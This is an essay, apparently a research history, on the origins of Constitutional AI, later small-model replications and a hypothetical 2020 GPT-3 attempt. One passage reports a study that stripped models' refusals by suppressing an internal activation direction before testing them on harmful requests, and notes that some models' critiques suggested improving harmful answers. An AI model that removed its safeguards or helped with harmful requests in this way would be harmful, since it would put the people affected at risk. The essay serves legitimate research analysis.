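| Provocative prompts | 5,784 conversations, 2020 | 42,496 prompts from people and 140,335 from a model |
| A model that revises on request | GPT-3, 2020 | An assistant trained by RLHF to be helpful |
| Written reasoning | Scratchpads, 2021 | Chain-of-thought prompting |

Every part existed in some form before 2022, but the earlier versions came from different organisations and served different purposes. The 5,784 conversations, for example, came from Facebook's work on safety classifiers.

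The need for the method also arose late. Facebook had treated evasiveness as part of the solution. Anthropic came to see it as a problem after training its own assistant on human harm labels, work it published in April 2022. Constitutional AI followed eight months later, when the company already had the assistant, the prompts and the calibration results. The short gap suggests that having these in one place helped, although the models were also improving during those months.

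### Descent or parallel invention?

Many of the same people worked on constitutional AI and its precursors. Dario Amodei and Ethan Perez both co-wrote the constitutional AI paper. Amodei had also co-written the 2018 papers on iterated amplification and debate, and Perez had co-written the April paper on language feedback. Bai and colleagues thank Paul Christiano for discussions and Maja Trebacz, who had worked on Sparrow, for comments on a draft. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate paper, had also worked on Sparrow.

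Bai and colleagues also call the methods of three earlier papers "very similar" to their supervised stage. The description best fits Scheurer and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on answers it had revised in response to feedback. It fits Saunders and colleagues less well, because they didn't train on the revised answers. It hardly fits Zhao and colleagues, who gave their models ethical advice before the models answered and didn't have them revise their answers.

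According to the Constitutional AI paper's contribution statement, Jared Kaplan developed the main ideas in discussions with Yuntao Bai, Amanda Askell and Saurav Kadavath, and ran some of the first experiments. Bai then developed the method further and ran most of the experiments. The statement also credits conversations with many other colleagues, including Amodei and Perez, but doesn't trace any idea to an earlier paper.

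Shared authors show that people on the project knew about the earlier proposals, but not that anyone got the idea from them. Writers can cite a paper because they drew on it or because they noticed a resemblance afterwards. Bai and colleagues don't cite self-diagnosis, recursive reward modeling or pattern-exploiting training, although the labelling procedure in pattern-exploiting training nearly matches their comparison stage. They may not have known about this work, or they may have considered it less relevant.

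The evidence that Constitutional AI descended from earlier work is strongest where Bai and colleagues describe reusing that work directly. They present their method as an extension of RLHF, keep the training procedure from their April paper, and take red-team prompts from earlier experiments. They mention debate and amplification in one sentence, as proposals for scaling supervision. Parallel invention is more plausible for critique and revision, since several groups were working on it in the same year. Dated notes or early drafts could show more about where the ideas came from than the published papers do.

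### Small models in 2025 and 2026

If constitutional AI needs a very large model, it should fail on small ones. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried both stages on Llama 3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Zhang used about 10,000 revised answers for the first stage and 5,000 AI comparisons for the second, which trained the model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

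The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71 to 42 per cent, while the average score on a conversation test fell 9.8 per cent, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of this loss came from the second turn of the conversation. The assistant also sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to revised answers in the training data that contained strings of repeated emojis.

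Zhang concludes that self-improvement is an emergent property, appearing only in larger models. The experiment can't establish this, because it tested only one size and better data cleaning might have prevented the repetition. It also didn't test a small model on its own, since the model had first learned to follow instructions from text written by GPT-4, and GPT-4o, another large OpenAI model, made the comparisons. In Zhang's example about bank robbers, GPT-4o preferred an answer claiming the question would take too much research over one that condemned robbery. It was following a principle about toxicity and bias, which gives no reason to mark down an evasive answer.

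In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters critique and revise their answers, without training them to do so. They first removed the models' tendency to refuse by suppressing one direction in each network's internal activity, then gave them 90 harmful requests. The two Llama-based models made their answers much less harmful. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. When Llama 3.1 failed, it had usually identified the problem but added a warning instead of removing the harmful content.

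The models were all about the same size, so size can't explain these differences. Removing the refusals may have contributed to the poor results. It reduced Qwen2.5's accuracy on a test of common-sense morality from 73.7 to 53.7 per cent, close to guessing, yet the model still did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety. As in the OpenAI experiments, recognising a problem among fixed options was easier than writing a useful critique.

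The best of the four was a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Other small models may also have learned from text that larger ones wrote. So 8 billion parameters can be enough today, but a model of that size might not have been able to learn the same skills from the text available in 2020.

Training can also improve criticism directly. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes models that learn to predict a teacher's feedback, much as Weston's network did in 2016. The teacher has information that the models lack. After training, the models are significantly better at correcting themselves without the teacher. The researchers hypothesize that the outside signal prevents the harmful loops that biased self-feedback can cause.

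### An attempt with GPT-3 in 2020

If a team at OpenAI had tried constitutional AI soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, it would have had a good start, because OpenAI researchers, including Amodei and Christiano, published their work on RLHF for summaries that year.

GPT-3 could probably have revised some answers. In the word-removal test by Scheurer and colleagues, it succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time without InstructGPT's extra training. If the team generated four revisions of each answer and each had the same independent chance of success, the chance of getting at least one good revision would be

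1 − (1 − 0.385)⁴ ≈ 86 per cent

For the 6.7-billion-parameter version, it would be about 31 per cent. In practice, four attempts at the same answer would often fail for the same reason, so both figures are too high. Removing three named words is also easier than removing harm that nobody has pointed out.

The team would then need a judge to pick the good revisions and compare answers in the second stage. For blatant toxicity, a model could probably have done this, since the largest T5 model usually agreed with Perspective on Schick's mostly easy cases. Its probabilities would have been less reliable. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy poorly. They also studied corrections, such as fine-tuning the model or adjusting its probabilities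 afterwards. They didn't test GPT-3, and the lettered format that worked well for Kadavath and colleagues might have helped GPT-3.

The team would also have had no helpful assistant to write the first answers. It would have had to guide GPT-3 with worked examples instead, an approach Anthropic did not test in its later work.

The result would most likely have been a model that insulted people less and refused the most obvious requests for help with crimes, but handled subtle cases badly and was often evasive. Even that would have been unlikely with GPT-2, because the GPT-3 model closest in size to the largest GPT-2 almost never removed the right words.
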